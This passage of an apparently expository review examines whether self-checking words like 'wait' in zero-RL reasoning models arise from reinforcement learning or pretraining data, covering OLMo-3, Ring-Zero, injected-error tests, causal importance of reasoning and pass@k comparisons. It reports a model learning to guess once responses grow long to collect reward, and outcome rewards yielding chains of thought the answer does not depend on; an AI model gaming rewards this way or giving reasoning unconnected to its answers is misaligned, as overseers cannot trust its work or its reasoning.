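The median gain in accuracy overstates how much these models learned about mathematics. Kou and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9% before reinforcement learning and 76.0% after, a gain of 59 points. Liu and colleagues measured the same base model at 69.0% with no template, though they always took the most likely token while Kou and colleagues sampled more randomly. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero went from 10.8% to 91.4%, which Kou and colleagues attribute partly to its base model doing badly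 with the template. The runs still show that reinforcement learning can change a model's responses a great deal without introducing the word "wait".

Kou and colleagues' own runs are also weak evidence about what happens in a very long run, because they lasted only 400 steps and R1-Zero hardly used "wait" before step 4,000. The step counts are not exactly comparable, since the batch sizes and models differed.

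### The exception

"Wait" became much more common in only one run, General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, roughly a hundred times as often, though a starting rate based on one occurrence is very uncertain. Most uses were genuine self-corrections at the start of a sentence, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

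Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was latent in the base model. Alibaba describes a stage of Qwen3's pretraining with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, but it isn't clear whether this included chains of thought from reasoning models. Other runs on Qwen3 models produced rates close to the threshold. The same General-Reasoner recipe ended at 0.04 on the 14-billion-parameter base model. When Kou and colleagues ran their own GRPO recipe on Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, then fell to 0.03.

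The exception may resemble R1-Zero more than the other 17 runs do. V3-Base also wrote "wait" occasionally before reinforcement learning, and the word then became much more common. General-Reasoner shows that a word almost absent from the base model's responses can also become much more common, though the other Qwen3 runs show that it often doesn't.

### How OLMo-3 acquired it

For most models, researchers can only guess when a habit first appeared, because developers release little besides the finished base model. For OLMo-3, however, the Allen Institute for AI published the training data, along with copies of the 7-billion-parameter model saved at every stage of training.

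During the main part of OLMo-3's pretraining, "wait" never appeared more than 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The model then went through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, which included chains of thought from reasoning models. By the end of mid-training, the rate was about a hundred times higher, at 4.03, and 88.6% of the uses opened a sentence. A final stage of pretraining raised the rate to 4.94, still before any reinforcement learning.

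The timing makes it very likely that the mid-training data introduced the habit, though Kou and colleagues note that they traced its arrival only to a training stage, not to particular documents. They also found the word in the output of other recent base models. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base, whose pretraining data also included reasoning text, wrote it 4.95 times per 1,000 tokens, and the four Qwen3.5 base models they tested wrote it between 0.93 and 1.96 times. OLMo-2-7B, the older model in which Essential AI had found an ability to correct errors, wrote it only 0.16 times.

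Developers now often put reasoning text into pretraining, so a new zero-RL run may start from a base model that already writes like a reasoning model. "No demonstrations" in such a run means only that the developers added none between pretraining and reinforcement learning. By DeepSeek's account, V3-Base was different because its pretraining data predates the public release of reasoning models.

### What reinforcement learning did with an inherited "wait"

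The Allen Institute also applied zero-RL to the OLMo-3 base model. During that run, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, and it was 12.4 in the released model. Xiaomi's zero-RL run on MiMo-7B raised the rate from 4.95 to 6.62.

Kou and colleagues then trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the institute's run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. With a small penalty, weighted at 0.001 as in DeepSeek's companion run, the rate hardly changed across all responses and rose slightly among those that finished within the length limit. They recorded that result as undetermined under the criteria they had set in advance.

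"Wait" became more common under one recipe but not another, even though both runs started from the same base model. This suggests that the details of training matter more than any direct benefit of the word, since a word that spread because it helped the model find right answers should have become more common in every run. The increase may have been a side effect of something else that the institute's recipe favoured, or the word's frequency may have drifted. Kou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they cannot separate the effect of the recipe from chance differences between runs.

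They also tested whether reinforcement learning would amplify the use of "wait" in a model they had trained to write it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use the word, on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,". The fine-tuned model wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model never wrote it in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

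Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so the algorithm could have removed "wait" just by favouring shorter responses. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. Among responses that finished, the frequency of "wait" still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to almost zero.

This contrasts with Gandhi and colleagues' result, in which planted habits survived and improved the outcome. But Gandhi and colleagues planted whole patterns of reasoning and trained on a game in which backtracking helps. Kou and colleagues planted a word at the start of sentences in short, correct solutions, which often had nothing to go back and fix, so the reward did little to reinforce the word.

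The institute's zero-RL run also changed how OLMo-3 used the word "wait". The share of uses that took the form "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma, fell from 88.9% in the base model to 37.5% in the final model. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" rose from about 12% of uses to 21%. On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, it used "wait" 10 times before and 36 times after, in responses of similar length. Some of the uses in the later response introduced restatements of values that were already correct.

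OLMo-3's base model already produced repetitions like R1-Zero's "Wait, wait. Wait." before reinforcement learning, so such a repetition is poor evidence that something special has happened at that point in the reasoning.

### What the history of one word can establish

A model can check its work without writing "wait", and SimpleRL-Zoo's Mistral-Small-24B may be an example. Zeng and colleagues report that self-checking grew in models outside the Qwen family, yet Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from Mistral-Small-24B. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the model had given its final answer. The other matches were in garbled text.

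The word "wait" also does not always signal reflection. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training read samples of the word from OLMo-3's pretraining and judged only 2 of 27 uses from the main stage to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from mid-training. Even the very low rates of "wait" in older base models may therefore overstate how often they used it to reconsider something.

Kou and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Their comparisons are mostly observational, because the models differ in data and training recipe as well as in whether they use "wait". The tests were largely on English mathematics, and all the reinforcement learning runs used outcome rewards on models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while V3-Base has 671 billion. The study makes inheritance the most likely explanation for a "wait" in a zero-RL model of ordinary size, but it cannot show that R1-Zero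 also inherited its own.

### How far to trust word counts and model judges

The measured increase in reflection words can vary widely depending on which words are counted. In the institute's zero-RL run on OLMo-3, DeepSeek's ten words became 1.9 times as frequent per 1,000 tokens between the base model and the end of training. "Wait" alone became about 2.5 times as frequent, and SimpleRL-Zoo's list of seven keywords gave a 5.6-fold increase. All three results come from the same model, and none of them measures how many steps it actually checked.

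Asking a language model to identify self-checking avoids having to choose which words to search for, but it introduces the model's own errors. Kou and colleagues tested this with 60 sentences from OLMo-3's base model and a late point in its zero-RL run. Annotators agreed on whether each sentence revised something the model had written earlier, without seeing any machine's answer. Kou and colleagues then gave the same sentences to two model judges.

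| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions in the base model | Revisions late in the zero-RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Its labels imply that reinforcement learning halved the rate of revision, but the human labels suggest that the rate rose sharply. Yet its agreement with the panel on individual sentences looked respectable, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its mistakes were concentrated in the base model's text, so they distorted the trend much more than this score would suggest.

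GPT-4o, the judge in SimpleRL-Zoo, is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, and gpt-oss-20b closely followed the human labels in the audit. The audit is therefore a reason to check a judge's labels against human ones before trusting the trend they show, but not to discard every result that used a model as judge. Gandhi and colleagues' main finding depends less on such labels, because a program could check whether the primed Llama reached the target in Countdown.

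The human labels also complicate the case for inheritance. Kou and colleagues have strong evidence on where "wait" came from, but in this small sample, OLMo-3's base model rarely revised its work even though it often used the word. Actual revisions became much more frequent during reinforcement learning. The 15.9% estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 4.4% to 36.0%), but if it holds up in a larger sample, OLMo-3 may have picked up the vocabulary of self-checking in mid-training and learned to revise its work regularly only later.

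### Ring-Zero and the effect of scale

The strongest recent claim that self-checking emerges from reinforcement learning concerns a model larger than R1-Zero. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Ant Group. The model has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of which are active for each token. They used the same two-part reward as R1-Zero and the same group size of 16 responses.

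After this first stage, the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 questions, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Tang and colleagues then collected its correct responses, trimmed them, fine-tuned the original base model on them and continued with more reinforcement learning. Only the first stage is zero-RL in the strict sense, because the later stages began from a model already fine-tuned on those responses.

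Tang and colleagues report that the model spontaneously developed five behaviours:

- human-sounding remarks, such as complaints and self-praise
- numbered steps and headings
- checking its own results
- trying several approaches to the same problem
- giving up and guessing as a response grew long, which they call "context anxiety"

They argue that these behaviours make hand-designed training methods for producing them redundant.

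Tang and colleagues illustrate self-checking with a response to a problem about the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank. The model reaches the correct answer, compares it with the standard formula, rechecks an integral and concludes that "all methods agree". But the comparison begins with "Looking up similar problems", and Tang and colleagues describe no search tool. The phrase reads like something a person would write with a book or browser open, so at least part of this self-check seems to imitate human text.

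Tang and colleagues similarly attribute the model's human-sounding remarks, such as "brain fart" and "nailed it", to forum discussions and informal reasoning in the pretraining data. If the remarks could have come from forums, so could the self-checks that people write alongside them.

"Context anxiety" is more plausibly a product of the reward. In the example, the model struggles to count the triangles in a grid and writes "I will proceed to make an educated guess." A response that runs past the length limit earns nothing, while a guess in the right format earns the format reward and may be correct. Training would therefore favour responses that stop in time. The base model could already write a sentence like this, but the reward gave it a new use in ending a response before the limit.

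Tang and colleagues show examples of these behaviours from the trained model and describe them as emergent, but they do not count any of them in the base model. Liu and colleagues filled the same gap for R1-Zero by testing V3-Base.

One comparison does favour scale. Tang and colleagues also trained a smaller Ling-2.5 model, with 104 billion parameters, and had to add a hand-designed reward to guide it towards structured formatting and self-verification. The trillion-parameter model didn't need that reward. Reinforcement learning may be able to build self-checking only in a large enough model, or the larger base model may have learned more self-checking from its data, so that it appeared often enough for the ordinary reward to amplify. It isn't possible to tell which without counts of self-checking in the two base models.

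### What Ring-Zero's base model had seen

Tang and colleagues do not describe the training data of Ling-2.5-1T-Base. inclusionAI, the Ant Group team that built the model, gives only the size of the pretraining data in its model card, *Ling 2.5 1T*. The data grew from 20 trillion tokens in the previous generation to 29 trillion. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose about their models, lists the pretraining datasets as undisclosed.

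More is known about the previous generation, Ling 2.0. Its technical report, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), describes main pretraining in two halves of 10 trillion tokens each. Mathematics, code and other reasoning data made up 32% of the first half and 46% of the second, or about 7.8 trillion tokens in all. The developers say they chose this high proportion to lay a foundation for the model's reasoning abilities. A mid-training stage on more specialised data followed.

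inclusionAI's *Ling 1T*, the card for the largest model of that generation, describes the pretraining data as "reasoning-dense" and mentions a chain-of-thought process that spanned mid-training and post-training. So the predecessor of Ring-Zero's base model had probably practised writing chains of thought before it ever reached reinforcement learning. It would be surprising if its developers had dropped this from the next generation, but they have not published enough to confirm that they kept it.

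If they did keep it, Ling-2.5-1T-Base had more in common with OLMo-3 than with V3-Base, and Ring-Zero's self-checking is weaker evidence of discovery than R1-Zero's, even though Ring-Zero is the larger model. In discussing the limits of their method, Tang and colleagues write that zero-RL can build only on knowledge from pretraining and cannot invent mathematical concepts or proof techniques absent from that data. They do not apply the same reasoning to self-verification, which they list as an emergent behaviour and say the model discovered "from scratch".

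## Whether the self-checking does any work

The outcome reward could have selected for R1-Zero's self-checks if they find errors and so lead to more correct answers. If they find nothing, they may have become more common only because they occur alongside something else that improves the answers. Knowing where the checks came from isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

Training can reinforce re-checking even if it improves accuracy only slightly. If a re-check in the earlier two-strategy example had raised the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points instead of 20, the gradient would have been a tenth as large but pointed the same way. R1-Zero's reward also did not penalise extra tokens unless a response hit the length limit, so re-checking could become more common even if it wasted tokens.

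### Comparing responses with and without checks

Comparing the accuracy of responses with and without self-checking is misleading if it pools different questions. Hard questions tend to produce more mistakes and also longer responses, with more opportunities to check, so checking could look harmful even if it helped. When Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions, its wrong responses averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965. They suspect that the wrong responses were longer because they came mostly from harder questions.

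Liu and colleagues avoided this by comparing responses to the same question. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected on its own work at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and separated those with self-reflection from those without. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate.

This is weak evidence that self-checking doesn't help. Responses with self-reflection were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions. R1-Zero also solves most MATH questions reliably, so on some of them responses with and without self-reflection may both have scored close to 100%, leaving no room for checking to help.

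Comparing responses to the same question also leaves some bias, because a model may check more when an attempt is going badly. Suppose a model's first attempt at a question is right 70% of the time. It re-checks 20% of its right attempts and 80% of its wrong ones. Re-checking corrects half of the wrong attempts it re-checks and doesn't spoil any right ones.

| Responses | Share of all responses | Right at first | Right in the end |
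|---|---|---|---|
| With a re-check | 38% | 37% | 68% |
| Without a re-check | 62% | 90% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 82% |

Re-checking raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 82%, yet responses with a re-check are 22 points less accurate than those without one. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with checks that have no effect, but also with useful checks that appear mostly when R1-Zero is having difficulty.

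The same problem affects a much larger study. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million responses from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models at successive points in GRPO training. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, maths problems and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labelled shifts, where a response abandons one strategy for another, and its labels agreed well with human ones on the maths problems. Shifts occurred in about 6.3% of responses, did not become more common with training, and usually coincided with lower accuracy.

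d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shifts are symptoms of instability and not a mechanism for self-correction. Lower accuracy alone can't establish that, since the useful re-checks in the table also coincide with it. Their formal definition of an "aha moment" is a better test. It requires a question that every earlier version of the model had mostly failed, with few shifts in those earlier responses. The current version must then be more accurate in responses with a shift than in its responses to that question overall. On such a question, few first attempts are likely to be right, so there are few easy successes to make the unchecked responses look good. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found almost no cases that met this definition.

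But these models also improved little in training. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 31% to 35% on MATH-500 and stayed near zero on Rush Hour. The largest gain by any model was about 8 points, whereas R1-Zero gained more than 60 on AIME 2024. A model that learns to solve few new questions has few chances to produce an "aha moment". The prompts also invited reconsideration, which R1-Zero's template did not.

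### What happens after the first answer

Another approach is to compare a response's answer before and after checking. This avoids the bias because each response serves as its own control. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. The models included a later version of R1 and several smaller models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, but not R1-Zero. Kang and colleagues had a language model mark each line where a response reached a possible final answer, and treated everything after the first such line as reflection. People who reviewed 426 of these marks judged 94% correct.

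More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually accounted for less than 2%. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Kang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short as soon as a detector found a first answer. Its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its responses became 30% shorter. Accuracy fell most on AIME 2025, by 5.8 points. So the text after the first answer improved accuracy, though not by much for its length.

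Reinforcement learning hardly changed how much reflection after the first answer contributed to accuracy. Kang and colleagues compared two supervised fine-tuned models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Supervised training had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on solutions with six answers were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on solutions with one, and nearly all the gain came from better first answers. More examples of corrected mistakes did not make the models better at correcting their own. Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with more reflection helped because they exposed the models to several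 approaches to the same problem.

These results are good evidence against the idea that reasoning models succeed mainly by finishing a solution, looking back and repairing it. They provide much less evidence about checks made along the way, which Kang and colleagues count as part of the first attempt. R1-Zero's "aha moment" would count as part of it too, because the model interrupts itself at a fourth-degree equation, before it has any answer.

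Kang and colleagues also found more reflection on easier problem sets than harder ones, because the models reached a first answer sooner and then kept confirming it. Difficulty can therefore bias a pooled comparison in either direction, depending on what counts as a check.

### Removing or adding the words

A more direct test is to change the text and see how the answers change. One method, NoWait, sets the logits of 17 words such as "wait" to minus infinity so that the model can never choose them. According to Kou and colleagues, the original study by Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning lose little accuracy without such words.

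This suggests that words like "wait" matter little in themselves, but a model that can't write them can still recompute a sum or try another method.

Results from the small Qwen model that Kou and colleagues taught to write "Wait," support the same conclusion about the word. With the longer length limit, the model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2% as reinforcement learning removed the word. The accuracy of a control model taught to start sentences with "Next," rose from 40.2% to 66.6%. Teaching the model to write "Wait," therefore gave it no clear advantage.

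Adding a prompt to reconsider can help. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let a model finish its response, then ran it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." They measured the model's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when the model is almost certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. When the first response had high entropy, a second run with a cue to reconsider improved accuracy, by 8.4 points on MATH-500. Shifts in reasoning that the models made on their own did not reliably help, even under high uncertainty. These models could therefore benefit from reconsidering, but seldom did so in a way that helped. Some of the gain may have come from attempting the problem again rather than from the wording of the cue.

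Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after correct steps in OLMo-3's reasoning. According to a model judge, the final version from the zero-RL run revised the step 20.8% of the time after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". For the base model, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%. But the judge missed almost three-quarters of the revisions that human labellers identified. An alternative measure, which looked for changed values, was even less reliable, so Kou and colleagues regard the test as inconclusive.

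The judge also reported a large effect of "Wait," in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which never writes the word on its own. If this result is right, a base model may respond to "Wait," simply because people often change their minds after it in ordinary text.

### The injected-error test

Kou and colleagues got clearer results by testing whether OLMo-3 writes "wait" in response to mistakes. For each problem, they took a series of correct reasoning steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. They repeated this at several points in the zero-RL run.

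| Model | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| End of the zero-RL run | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The word became more common in both cases, so the percentages alone don't show whether the model got better at noticing errors or just quicker to write "wait". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two:

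d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often "wait" follows an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it follows a correct step. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the word distinguishes errors from correct steps. The criterion, c, is lower when the model writes "wait" more readily.

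At the end of training, z(73.7%) is 0.63 and z(25.4%) is −0.66. Their difference gives a d′ of 1.29, and their sum, which is close to zero, gives a c of 0.01. If training had only made the model more likely to write "wait", d′ would have stayed at 0.77. With the same final criterion, the word would then have followed about 65% of errors and 35% of correct passages. It followed 73.7% of errors and 25.4% of correct passages, so it became a better signal of mistakes as well as more frequent.

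The connection between "wait" and errors strengthened. Kou and colleagues had expected the word to lose that connection, because GRPO also reinforces "wait" when there is no error to correct. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that "wait" was a mere ritual in this run.

Even so, most uses of "wait" may follow correct steps. If 5% of steps contained an error and the test percentages held for every step, only about 13% of the final model's "waits" would follow an error, up from 11% in the base model. A model can therefore respond to errors even if most of its checks confirm correct work, as Kang and colleagues found.

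The test also doesn't show that the model fixed the error, or that writing "wait" helped it do so. OLMo-3 became much better at maths during the run, and may have become better at recognising mistakes while still writing "wait" when it noticed one. In that case, its use of "wait" would reflect the improvement without having caused it. Kou and colleagues tested only arithmetic errors in a single zero-RL run, and found no consistent gain in sensitivity when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning. Sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter one.

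### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A check can only improve an answer if the answer depends on the chain of thought. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting a model's reasoning off at different points and forcing it to answer. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is:

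CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability the model gives its eventual answer after seeing only the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability is 90% before the reasoning starts and stays there, CIR is zero. If it stays at 5% for the first four-fifths of the reasoning and then jumps to 95%, CIR is about 0.57, using base-2 logarithms.

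Yu and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning contains enough information to reach an answer. They removed the stated answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer both times.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On 18, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

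To test whether the model needed to reason, Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer immediately. On puzzles where both measures ended below 0.15, this copy was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. Where either measure ended high, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. An outcome reward can therefore improve accuracy while leaving the model with a chain of thought it doesn't need.

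The weak results don't seem to reflect a fixed limit of the model. For eight puzzles with very low scores, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations before reinforcement learning, and causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Adding either measure to the reward also made the reasoning matter more to the answer, with similar accuracy.

These experiments differ from R1-Zero's run in important ways. Yu and colleagues started with small models already trained to follow instructions, and many of the puzzles, such as rotating a grid of numbers, may not require written reasoning. Causal importance rose on Countdown, the number game on which Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification helped. R1-Zero's competition problems are probably more like Countdown, since it is hard to see how a model could settle on the answer to a difficult AIME question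 before working through it.

That would make R1-Zero's chain of thought important as a whole, but not necessarily its self-checks, because a model may need every line of a calculation to reach an answer without benefiting from confirming it afterwards.

### What the evidence establishes about R1-Zero

Of these tests, only Liu and colleagues' comparison used R1-Zero. They found no consistent link between self-reflection and accuracy on the same question. Because they did not change the model's reasoning, their result cannot show whether the checks cause R1-Zero to get more answers right. Tests on other models provide all the evidence that most late checks only confirm an answer, that models can do without the word "wait", and that an outcome reward can leave reasoning unimportant.

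OLMo-3's zero-RL run is the closest substitute, and the injected-error test gives some reason to think R1-Zero's checks also respond to mistakes. But OLMo-3 had already learned "wait" from text generated by reasoning models, which V3-Base probably wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues ran both V3-Base and R1-Zero, so researchers with enough computing power could apply the injected-error test to both. They could also remove whole checks, not just the words that introduce them, to see whether R1-Zero's accuracy falls.

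Such a test could still underestimate what checking contributed during training. Liu and colleagues note that self-reflection may have helped R1-Zero explore, even if it doesn't make the finished model more accurate. Early in training, a second attempt within a response could have reached correct answers that the first attempt missed, giving GRPO more correct responses to reinforce. As first attempts improved, checking would have had fewer mistakes to catch.

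## Whether the training taught the model to solve new problems

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but these averages don't show whether it learned to solve questions that were beyond V3-Base. If V3-Base had a 15.6% chance on every question, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and training may only have made those successes more reliable. If it always solved the same few questions and no others, most of the questions R1-Zero solved would be ones V3-Base couldn't.

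Guo and colleagues lean towards the first possibility, writing that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. Other researchers have tried to settle the question on smaller models by giving the base model many attempts at each problem.

### Measuring success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, then:

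pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Researchers don't know q, so they sample n responses, count the c correct ones and calculate how often a random choice of k responses would include one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 2 of 256 responses are correct, pass@128 is about 75%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. This would happen if training raised a base model's success rate per attempt from 20% to 80% on half the problems in a test and lowered it from 1% to 0.1% on the other half.

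| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 50.1% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

The trained model is almost four times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve the harder half of the problems. This can happen because the same parameters determine how the model approaches every problem. An approach that works on the easier half can spread to the harder half and displace a rarer one that sometimes worked there.

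### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their zero-RL versions, varying the number of responses sampled per problem (k) up to 1,024. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

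The paper also lists which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. For programming, training began from a model that already followed instructions. In a sample of those problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not.

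In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level questions from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@256, training questions | Pass@1, test questions | Pass@256, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
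| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, accuracy on the test questions had more than doubled, with almost no drop in pass@256. After that, accuracy on the training questions kept rising, accuracy on the test questions hardly changed, and pass@256 fell. At 128 questions a step, the full run went through the 2,000 questions about 29 times, so part of the later drop in pass@256 may reflect repeated training on too few questions. DeepSeek says R1-Zero's run went through its questions only 1.6 times.

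The base model's advantage was also less consistent than Yue and colleagues suggest. When they compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test questions. All six did so on MATH-500, though the base model had already reached 96.2% there. Their results support the claim that training added few new solutions much better than they support the claim that it always removes some.

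Small tests make such losses look more certain than they are. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that such training "does not expand" what a model can solve. On a 30-question test, those pass@64 scores would mean 20 and 19 solved problems, so the loss may be a single question.

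### Lucky guesses

A base model can also score well at large k by reaching correct answers for bad reasons. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems to check whether it was valid. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard questions it answered correctly, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the model could guess without reasoning. They then found valid solutions from the base model for 5 of 6 hard questions, leaving out an ambiguous seventh, and from the trained model for 4 of 6.

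One of the base-model solutions they print as correct shows how difficult this judgement can be. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number, writes that "there is an error in our calculations", and reaches the right answer, 73, on its third try. But its last calculation gives 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905, and the two mistakes cancel. The model used a sound method rather than guessing blindly, but it was lucky to get the right number.

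*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. The paper found that base models often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so the trained models compare more favourably on this measure. A small reasoning model checked the solutions, and such judges can be biased. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, mislabelled far more of the sentences OLMo-3 wrote before reinforcement learning than of those it wrote afterwards.

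Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues also saw the curves cross on programming problems, where a response has to pass a series of tests and a guess almost never will.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could teach a model to solve problems its base model can't. Their run of 450 steps, with 1,024 responses per step, generated about 460,000 responses, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million generated in R1-Zero's training.

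Researchers at Nvidia tested longer training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and periodically replaced the reference model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. They reported gains that remained when the models were allowed many attempts per problem (large k), including on tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt.

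The Nvidia run is the most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues' conclusion, but it started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning of R1, a much stronger model, and not from a base model. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning does extend what a small model can solve, so the Nvidia run may have drawn out abilities the model had already learned from R1's examples.

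A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could also still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%. At a rate of 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one correct response, which GRPO could reinforce.

If training combined existing moves into new procedures, the gain should be easy to see in a pass@k test. In the earlier six-move example, the base model would have about a 0.1% chance of completing the sequence at least once in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model would almost certainly complete it. Yue and colleagues found almost no such gain, but their training runs may have been too short, or their training questions may not have rewarded the separate moves.

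*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training stalls because the problems that most need a new approach produce no correct responses to learn from, and claims that a curriculum can overcome this. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead over their base models as the number of attempts per problem rose. But that test stopped at 16 attempts, and Yue and colleagues mostly found base models overtaking trained ones after more attempts than that.

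### Gains from random and wrong rewards

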